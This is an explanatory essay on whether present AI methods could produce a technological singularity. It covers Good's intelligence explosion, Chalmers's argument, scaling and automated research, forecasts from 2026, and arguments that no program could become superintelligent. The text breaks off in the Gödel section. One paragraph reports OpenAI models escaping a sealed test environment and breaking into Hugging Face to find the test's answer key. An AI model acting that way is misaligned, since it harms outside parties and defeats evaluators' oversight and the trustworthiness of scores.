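# Could today's programmed AI bring about a technological singularity? The positions, the evidence and the ethical, economic and epistemic arguments about risk

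## What the words singularity, superintelligence and programmed AI mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for humans to predict or control. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a place at which a quantity grows without limit or becomes undefined, as density does at the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to human history in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. Von Neumann said that technology was changing life ever faster and seemed to be heading for a point past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers gave the word several meanings, and much of the current disagreement over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about a singularity, or already has, comes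 from these differences.

### Three claims under one name

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

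Good's argument describes a feedback loop but gives no timetable. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems over successive generations. An intelligence explosion, as the term is usually used today, occurs when each generation builds a better successor faster than the last did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's passage at length and concluded from it that people's ability to foresee the future has a limit. He placed the singularity at the point where people must discard their existing models of the world. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can consider possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would open a similar gap, and people could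 not foresee what would happen beyond it. Vinge reported that writers of careful science fiction already felt an opaque wall across the future, and that it was getting nearer. This limit on foresight also supports an argument about risk. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he defined it as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human life irreversibly. He expects it around 2045. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection of essays for and against the idea, sets out the reasoning behind such forecasts: technological progress has long been accelerating, there are good reasons to expect the acceleration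 to last several more decades, and if it does, it will transform bodies, minds, societies and economies, so the transformation is likely. This argument does not require a machine to design its own successor.

Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that these claims support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Suppose someone predicts what the world will be like in 2099 by assuming that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, will continue after smarter-than-human AI arrives. This forecast contradicts Vinge because it assumes we can predict what minds smarter than ours will do. It also contradicts Good because machines that redesign themselves at electronic speed would improve faster than Moore's law predicts.

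The philosopher David Chalmers sorted the meanings by strength instead. In the loose sense that Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, records, the word covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's explosion. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity, and some arithmetic shows how that could even come up. Let the speed of computers double for every two years of work that their designers put in, and let AI systems of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the total is

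2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time infinitely many doublings would have gone by. Physics forbids the infinity, as Chalmers says, though a process that stopped at the physical limits might still go far beyond human capacity. An ordinary exponential curve behaves quite differently. Its doubling time stays constant, it never reaches infinity at any date, and no point on it is special. Someone who says that AI is improving exponentially has not yet said that there will be a singularity in Good's sense or in the strict one.

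### Acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence

These disagreements led Eden and colleagues to ask whether the notion was coherent. They found that all the accounts shared two features: acceleration in the growth of some quantity, and discontinuity, meaning a turning point in human history. They counted a text as being about a technological singularity if and only if it included both. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) later added superintelligence as an explicit third feature, noting that the earlier definition had left it implicit.

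The formula is useful mainly because speakers must fill in its details, starting with what is accelerating. Writers have proposed computations per second per dollar, economic output, energy use and intelligence itself, which need not rise together. *Against the singularity hypothesis* therefore makes the choice of a quantity the first component of any such hypothesis. The discontinuity might take hours or decades. Writers usually compare it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape and an outside observer can see nothing.

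The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence is coming, but he regards this as one more step in a long cosmic series, no more important than earlier ones. By Eden's definition, Chaisson forecasts superintelligence without a singularity.

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. As a rough measure, Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. This is a much higher standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common name for AI that matches humans in all intellectual areas. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine with superintelligent output counts whether or not it is conscious. That seems right here, since the effects on the world depend on the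 output.

A superintelligence need not be a machine. Eden distinguishes a singularity of artificial minds from one of enhanced humans, and complains that the press confuses the two. Kurzweil's forecast, in which people merge with their technology, is largely about enhanced humans. The question of whether programmed AI could bring about a singularity is about artificial minds.

### What "programmed" means for a system that learns

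Programmed AI is AI that runs as a program on digital computers, whether people wrote its behaviour by hand or training produced it. The two cases differ a good deal, as a junk mail filter shows.

In the older style of AI, a programmer writes the rules. A spam filter, for example, might move a message to the junk folder if it contains the word "prize" and comes from an unknown sender. Because a programmer wrote everything the filter does, a programmer can find the faulty line and rewrite it when the filter goes wrong.

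Alternatively, the programmer writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a separate training program that sets them. The formula might assign a weight to each word and add up the weights for the words in a message, with a total above zero meaning junk. The weights start out random. The training program runs the formula on a message that a person has already sorted, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. If *w* stands for all the weights and *L*(*w*) for the error, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η∇*L*(*w*), where the gradient ∇*L*(*w*) is the direction in which the error grows fastest and η is a small step size. After many thousands of messages the filter works, though nobody wrote a rule about prizes.

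Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, apply the same recipe on an enormous scale. The formula is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. It has billions of weights or more. In the first stage of training, the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. The error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next, so the error is large when the network confidently predicts the wrong word. Developers then train the network by trial and error. It attempts mathematics problems or programming tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, and one of the main objections to present systems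 is based on this.

By itself, a trained model only turns an input into an output. To make it carry out a task, developers put it inside another hand-written program, a loop, which supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model outputs a request for a tool, and the loop runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is finished. To give the model a memory, the loop can save notes in files and add them to the input later. Developers call the model and loop together an agent. An agent can work on a problem for hours without any change in the model's weights, because the input and notes hold the new information.

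"Present methods" are large neural networks trained on data and by trial and error, and run as agents with tools and memory. They are programmed only in a limited sense. People wrote the training program and the loop that runs the agent, but not the weights, and no one can tell from the source code what the model will do. The old complaint that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do fits a hand-written mail filter far better than a trained network. An argument that no computation could be intelligent would apply to both.

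Chalmers named four routes by which people might reach human-level AI:

- direct programming, in which people write the whole program from scratch, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world;
- machine learning, in which they write an initial system and a learning algorithm and expose it to the right environment;
- artificial evolution, in which they vary and select among a population of AI systems;
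- brain emulation, in which they simulate a brain neuron by neuron.

Present systems were built through machine learning, and people directly programmed only the training code and the loop around the model. They are not brain emulations, because the units in a neural network are inspired by neurons but do not copy any actual brain. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out any of the other routes to AI. Much earlier, Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is closer to current practice than most guesses of the time.

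### Three questions that people run together

"Could today's programmed AI bring about a singularity?" can mean any of the following:

- Could any program do it, by whatever method someone found it?
- Could present methods do it, given more computing power, more data and ordinary refinement?
- Could present methods do it indirectly, once AI carries out the research?

A proof that no computation can amount to superintelligence would rule out superintelligence in any programmed AI, including any program an AI researcher might later write. A proof that present methods must stall would show much less, since people might still discover a better algorithm.

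Most arguments overlook the indirect route. Even if large neural networks, trained and run as they are now, can never become superintelligent, they might be good enough at research to find a method that can produce superintelligence. Chalmers's own case for an intelligence explosion starts from machines above the human level. He allowed that in principle it could start lower, with any system able to design a significantly better one, which could then do the same, though he did not find it obvious that such systems would exist. Anyone who says that today's models lack some essential ability is therefore arguing only against the direct route. To rule out the indirect route as well, they would have to show that AI systems doing research could not supply what is missing.

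### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 the heads of several AI companies were using the word "singularity" in public, but hardly any two of them meant the same thing by it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself. Altman had been more careful in an essay of June 2025, which Shivam recalls in *AI singularity explained*. There he wrote of a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that updates its own code with complete autonomy. If he meant the same on the podcast, he was claiming accelerating change, in Kurzweil's sense, with a first trace of Good's loop.

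Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" on X three days earlier. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that his evidence was AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These abilities are striking and arrived sooner than many people expected, which makes Musk's claim somewhat similar to Vinge's, but neither example involves a machine building its successor.

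Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in May that humanity stood "in the foothills of the singularity", and called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal, which places the event itself in the future. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, and press accounts often count him among believers in the singularity. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His two statements are consistent, because matching human intelligence is different from a runaway increase in intelligence.

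In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He considered the possible definitions and argued that none had been met, since people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with them and can still see some way ahead. Executives continued to use the word after the summer. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He introduced it in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) with the view that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", because AI had begun to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously. Researchers who work on making AI safe have mostly stopped using the word, according to AISafety.info, an educational site.

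Shivam collects several specialists' replies to Altman, given to Business Insider. Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with him. Barrat's criterion was whether people still control AI. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that its models, during a test of their hacking skills with some safeguards deliberately lowered, had escaped their sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. To Barrat, this showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". It did show that OpenAI had lost control of a test. But the models were seeking the test's answer key to maximise their score, as people had set them to do, and the episode did not involve AI improving AI.

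Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that anyone could tell whether the singularity had begun, since a traveller who falls into a black hole notices nothing on crossing the event horizon. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current systems.

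Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, judged Altman's claim by Good's meaning. Russell did not believe that AI had crossed the threshold and doubted that Altman believed it, because Altman had said the month before that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. This reply is the easiest to check because it makes the claim depend on how much of the work of producing better AI is done by existing AI, which a company can measure.

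## The case that today's methods lead to superintelligence

Good needed only a few sentences to argue for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers rebuilt the argument from numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The premises are:

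1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++, or superintelligence, before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon after" within decades, so his claim about dates is much weaker than those of people who make the same case today. Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers deliberately kept this definition narrow, because if it covered anything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivially true.

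### Human-level AI and the extendible method

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Chalmers doesn't mention language models in either argument, and in 2010 he thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

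Some critics believe that the brain does something no algorithm can do. Chalmers replies that AI need not be a computational system at all. This answers the objection to his premise, but it doesn't support the narrower claim that a program on a digital computer could reach the human level.

The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve and that yields more intelligent systems when they do. If AI comes from such a method, AI+ follows more or less by definition, so the premise needs an argument that AI will come from one. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because although it creates human-level intelligence every day, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Direct programming is extendible, because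 almost every program written so far could be better in several ways. So is machine learning, because people can improve the learning algorithm or let the learning run longer.

An opponent could answer that human intelligence is at a peak, with no easy path from minds like ours to smarter ones. Chalmers found this possible but not very plausible. The objection has a stronger version for language models, because a system that learns by predicting human writing might level off near the ability of the people who wrote it. The best reply is that trial-and-error training scores a proof or program on whether it works, even if it looks little like what a person would have written. AI has now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

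### The proportionality thesis

The third premise comes from Good, and Chalmers spells out the assumption behind it. Here AI₀ stands for the designers of the first AI+, AI₁ for the first AI+ itself, AI₂ for its successor and so on, and δ is the gap in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. Chalmers assumes that whenever one system is more intelligent than another by at least δ, it can design a system at least δ more intelligent than anything the other could design. He calls this the proportionality thesis, meaning that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Given this thesis, every AIₙ can produce an AIₙ₊₁, and enough steps lead to superintelligence. He adds that the steps should come quickly, because these designers would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

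Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is a little over 100. Now suppose that returns diminish, in an example Chalmers gives himself, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. The product

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …

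never passes about 1.21. Each machine still builds a better one, for ever, and the whole series ends up 21% above its starting point. Showing that AI can improve AI is therefore not enough. The improvements must also keep up their size, and this is the step that the philosopher David Thorstad attacks in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

Chalmers conceded that the thesis is unlikely to hold for all systems and without limit. He needs it to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, over a limited number of generations, perhaps a hundred. He also recognized that more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

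He also gives a version of the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It requires only a self-amplifying capacity, one whose growth brings at least proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Any other ability that rises with this capacity would then take off too. His example is programming, and some kinds of reasoning might plausibly rise with it, though wisdom and happiness might not. The argument people defend in 2026 is much like this version.

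### From scaling to automated research

The present version starts from scaling, that is, raising capability by using more computing power, data and model size. When developers increase all three together, a language model's error on text it has never seen falls along a smooth curve, roughly

L(C) = L∞ + a·C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the compute used in training, a and b are constants found by experiment, and L∞ is the error that no model could remove, because human writing is never wholly predictable. If b were 0.1, halving the removable part of the error would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand times as much compute. So the curve gives a reason to expect that bigger training runs will produce better models, and also that each further gain will cost far more than the last.

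The curve describes errors in predicting words. Developers have repeatedly observed that lower error brings more useful abilities, and the record is strong, but they cannot derive this link. One well-known trend tracks the length of software task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. That length has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024, according to Williams's *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the training method behind modern chatbots, told a Toronto audience in November that the present pace cannot last indefinitely but that he saw no evidence it would slow within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

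Scaling by itself gives steady improvement at rising cost. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over the work of improving AI. Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay the policy writer published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, lists the assumptions needed to expect this soon: AI research consists largely of finding optimisations in complex software, designing and running experiments on training, and building interfaces; much of that work is software engineering; the models are already competent at it; and the laboratories mean what they say about automating it.

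Anthropic's account of its own history, *When AI builds itself*, fits this picture. Its staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents write whole files. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (May 2026) concluded, reluctantly by his own account, that AI research would be automated from end to end. This too is an extrapolation. AI has progressed from snippets to files to much larger pieces of work, and Clark expects it to go on to do the whole research process.

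### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, tried to give a reason why it should. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. Soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027, he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field. A single system like that would count as AI+ on Chalmers's scale. The argument that AI+ would lead to AI++ still depends on the proportionality thesis.

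Patel's main evidence is progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks this happened because a program can check the answers and the AI can practise for thousands of rounds. Wherever both are true, he says, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He argues that AI research has the same features, because a researcher can try a new training method and measure whether the model improves.

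The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel agrees, but argues that AI's main strength, tireless search combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, should be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and they value a long list of settled conjectures mostly for the theories it may prompt. An AI company wants whatever recipe trains a better model, whether or not anyone can say why it works, and Patel says that deep learning has needed little new theory in the past fifteen years.

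He offers the example of the transformer, the network design published in 2017 on which nearly all language models depend. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main components had already been published. He may be right, but discoveries always look easier in hindsight, and one case isn't enough to tell how many similar discoveries remain.

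The comparison with mathematics is weakest when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a finished proof with certainty and little computation. An experiment on a training method uses more compute, gives noisy results, and may come out differently on a model a thousand times larger. According to BetaKit, Christiano, who draws the same comparison, grants that machine learning is messier and more short of compute, but adds that the companies are putting much more money and attention into it.

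Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate that AI already works at about ten times human speed and would not stop for nights or weekends, so each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one. Compared with a 40-hour week, the multiple is 10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42, and it rises to about 50 if the human does 34 hours of real work. Patel forecasts a much smaller speedup in progress, with AI advancing as much in one year as it did between GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and GPT-6 in 2026. That would be about six times the earlier pace, from a workforce with many copies of each researcher, so the forecast allows for a lot of wasted effort and waiting on experiments.

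### Patel's replies to his critics

Eleven days later, Patel (2026) answered readers' comments in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader used AI at work all day and saw nothing like what the essay described. Patel partly agreed, saying that current AI is worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not replace his video editor. But he argues that GPT-6, though also narrow, is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. AI researchers produce better ways of learning, which improve a model's abilities generally. An AI that is good at just this job could therefore lead to one that is good at most others.

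This is the indirect route, so a list of ordinary jobs that today's models fail at doesn't refute him. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, describes two views of this in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). Some people think that language models match patterns in what has come before and are poorly suited to conceptual leaps. Others think that the models have absorbed enough human ideas to build and test systems quite unlike themselves.

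Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is deciding what to measure. A system trained to raise a score often learns to do so without gaining the ability the score was meant to measure. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's error on unseen text, how fast an AI masters a video game it has never played, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Better learning methods also tend to work on other tasks too. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images.

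I think he is right to rely on the error on unseen text, which is hard to cheat as long as the text really is unseen. The video games are less convincing, because a developer who adopts that test will train on thousands of games, and the next one will be more familiar.

Patel has the most trouble answering an objection he made himself in June, when he argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that AI had improved mainly through more and better data. A person takes in about 200 million words and word fragments by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Companies also pay experts in many fields, hundreds for each skill, to write examples and mark the model's attempts. If progress depends on this kind of data, a faster researcher doesn't help much.

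To find out where the gains in data came from, Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mostly through better ways to filter text and generate it artificially, and machine learning researchers can do both without knowing law or medicine. The study covers only the first stage of training, text prediction. Much of the expert material that worried Patel in June belongs to the later stages, and for those he relies on a prediction that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more practice environments than exist now. That seems plausible for tasks that a program can mark, but it is much less clear who would mark expert work, such as drafting merger agreements, on that scale.

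### How soon

Christiano goes further than Patel. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview released on 16 November, he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. He expects the increasing automation of AI development to raise both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it, and he thinks ten years of progress could happen in one. Excerpts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) show that his view was influenced by AI's recent performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and by a recent report from METR, which evaluates AI systems, on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own work.

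The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* outlines its sequence of events. AI first becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. Within a few months, it generates artificial data and practice environments for its successors and discovers a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a human does. This algorithm lets it learn new fields quickly, with only a little real-world experience needed to confirm that the learning has worked. Less than a year after automating its own improvement, it can transform the world. Everything after the first step depends on the new learning algorithm. Nobody has such an algorithm yet, so the scenario is a forecast that automated researchers would find one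 quickly.

The same group moved its forecasts earlier in November 2026, mainly because of the METR report. Its members now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, which one of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected around 2030. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that much of the discussion treats "research taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth trying, as the main thing humans are still needed for.

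OpenAI aims to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026 Hyperdimensional described the plan as hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. A company's target is poor evidence that something is possible, though it is better evidence of how money will be spent. Altman's "significant fraction" of the research is also a much weaker claim than full automation.

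There is some reason to take these forecasters seriously. Williams, who is himself sceptical of imminent superintelligence, recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the following five years has also held up surprisingly well. But these were mostly successes in predicting what AI would be able to do, and a forecaster could predict that correctly and still be wrong about whether runaway self-improvement will occur.

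### What would count against it

Chalmers himself says where his argument could fail, and the most likely weak point is the size of successive gains. If AI did most of the research and had enough compute for the experiments, but progress still did not speed up, the proportionality thesis would be in serious doubt.

Patel's claim that better scores on his measures bring general ability would also be in doubt if, over the next few years, models learned new games in minutes and solved hundreds of open problems but still could not take over a video editor's job. He could say once or twice that the methods needed more time to spread, but after several generations of models that would be hard to believe.

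The dates are easier to check, since an AI Futures Project forecast for 2027 can be tested in about a year and Patel's for 2030 not long after. Mowshowitz gives an automated AI researcher in 2027 a somewhat less than 50% chance, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil gives it about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If 2029 arrived without such an explosion, that would count against Kokotajlo's forecast but would hardly refute it, since even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect 40% of them not to happen.

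The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI development, just as Chalmers assumes in his premises that there are no defeaters. Several of the people who hold this view are now campaigning for a slowdown. If they succeed, the forecast dates will pass without the argument having been tested.

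## The case that no computer program could become superintelligent

If someone proved that programs have a limit that rules out superintelligence, the case that present methods could lead to a singularity would fail, though Chalmers's broader argument could still hold. Several philosophers, a mathematical physicist and a group of cognitive scientists have claimed to find such a limit. Most of their arguments concern what any program is or what any learning method can do, so if they are right, more compute will not help.

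### Complex systems and mathematical models

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) makes the most sweeping claim, that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, are both materialists, so they do not appeal to a soul. They argue that a computer can only execute algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings. Mathematics can model such a system only in part and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce what the system does, let alone surpass it.

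They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as a simple engine, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, a philosopher's reply to the book (Simon, 2024), lists the seven features they think put living things beyond modelling. The parts of the system change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps the system away from equilibrium, and the boundary between the system and its environment moves. Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, and the system is non-ergodic.

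In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a single gambler who wins and loses equally often loses 10% every two rounds, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is about 5% a round. The average over many gamblers is therefore a bad guide to what will happen to nearly all of them.

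Machine learning reduces a model's average error on past examples, and the error stays low on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings constantly produce situations outside that distribution, so a good score in training does not guarantee good performance later. People can cope with new situations without preparation, and Landgrebe and Smith call this ability intelligence.

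The weak point in the argument is the step from "no guarantee" to "impossible". A doctor with thirty years of good results has no mathematical guarantee that she will treat her next patient well, but she can still do so. Simon develops this objection by considering two meanings of "cope". If coping means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather, the stock market and other people, then humans do not cope. They pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion because they can't be sure of the weather, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, nobody has shown that a program could not do the same.

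Simon also distinguishes predicting what a particular brain will do from building something of the same general kind. No forecaster can tell which houses a hurricane will hit a week from now, but a simulation can produce a typical hurricane. Likewise, a program could be intelligent without matching any person's choices. He compares such a program to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but still made music.

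In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects to the word "impossible". He distinguishes the claim that nobody now knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports the first claim, but their conclusion depends on the second. Alan Turing proved a result of the stronger kind when he showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible, but people before Newton might have thought the same about calculus.

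AI also doesn't need a full model of the brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means getting the same results by any route, as aircraft fly without feathers. The history of chatbots supports him. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model and AGI is impossible. Language models now converse at length on almost any subject, although nobody has modelled the people they learned from. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith described such systems as partial models that are good at producing mostly correct syntax, which seems to leave out much of what they do.

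Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer two theoretical arguments that human-level AI is achievable. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. They point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights. The other argument is that the brain is a physical system and a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They reply that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They are right that neither argument proves human-level AI achievable, but developers of current systems are not trying to simulate the brain's particles.

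Landgrebe and Smith also answer people who point to test scores. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and found that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Memorised answers make a model look better than it is, but the audit also found tests that reject correct solutions, which make it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

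They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. AI proofs of long-open conjectures count against it, since nobody had written those proofs down. They could answer that mathematics, unlike conversation, has fixed rules. That would preserve the claim about human life in general, but it would concede some of the areas in which AI research is done.

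### Gödel's theorem

An older argument is that programs are limited even in mathematics. A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them, so a program that only proves theorems amounts to a formal system. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and construct a sentence G in its language that amounts to "G cannot be proved in F".

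Suppose F proved G. Arithmetic is strong enough to check proofs, so F would also prove that a proof of G exists. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G states, so G is true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that no program is equivalent to a human mind. They reasoned that a human mathematician given any consistent formal system can see that its Gödel sentence G is true, while the system cannot prove G.

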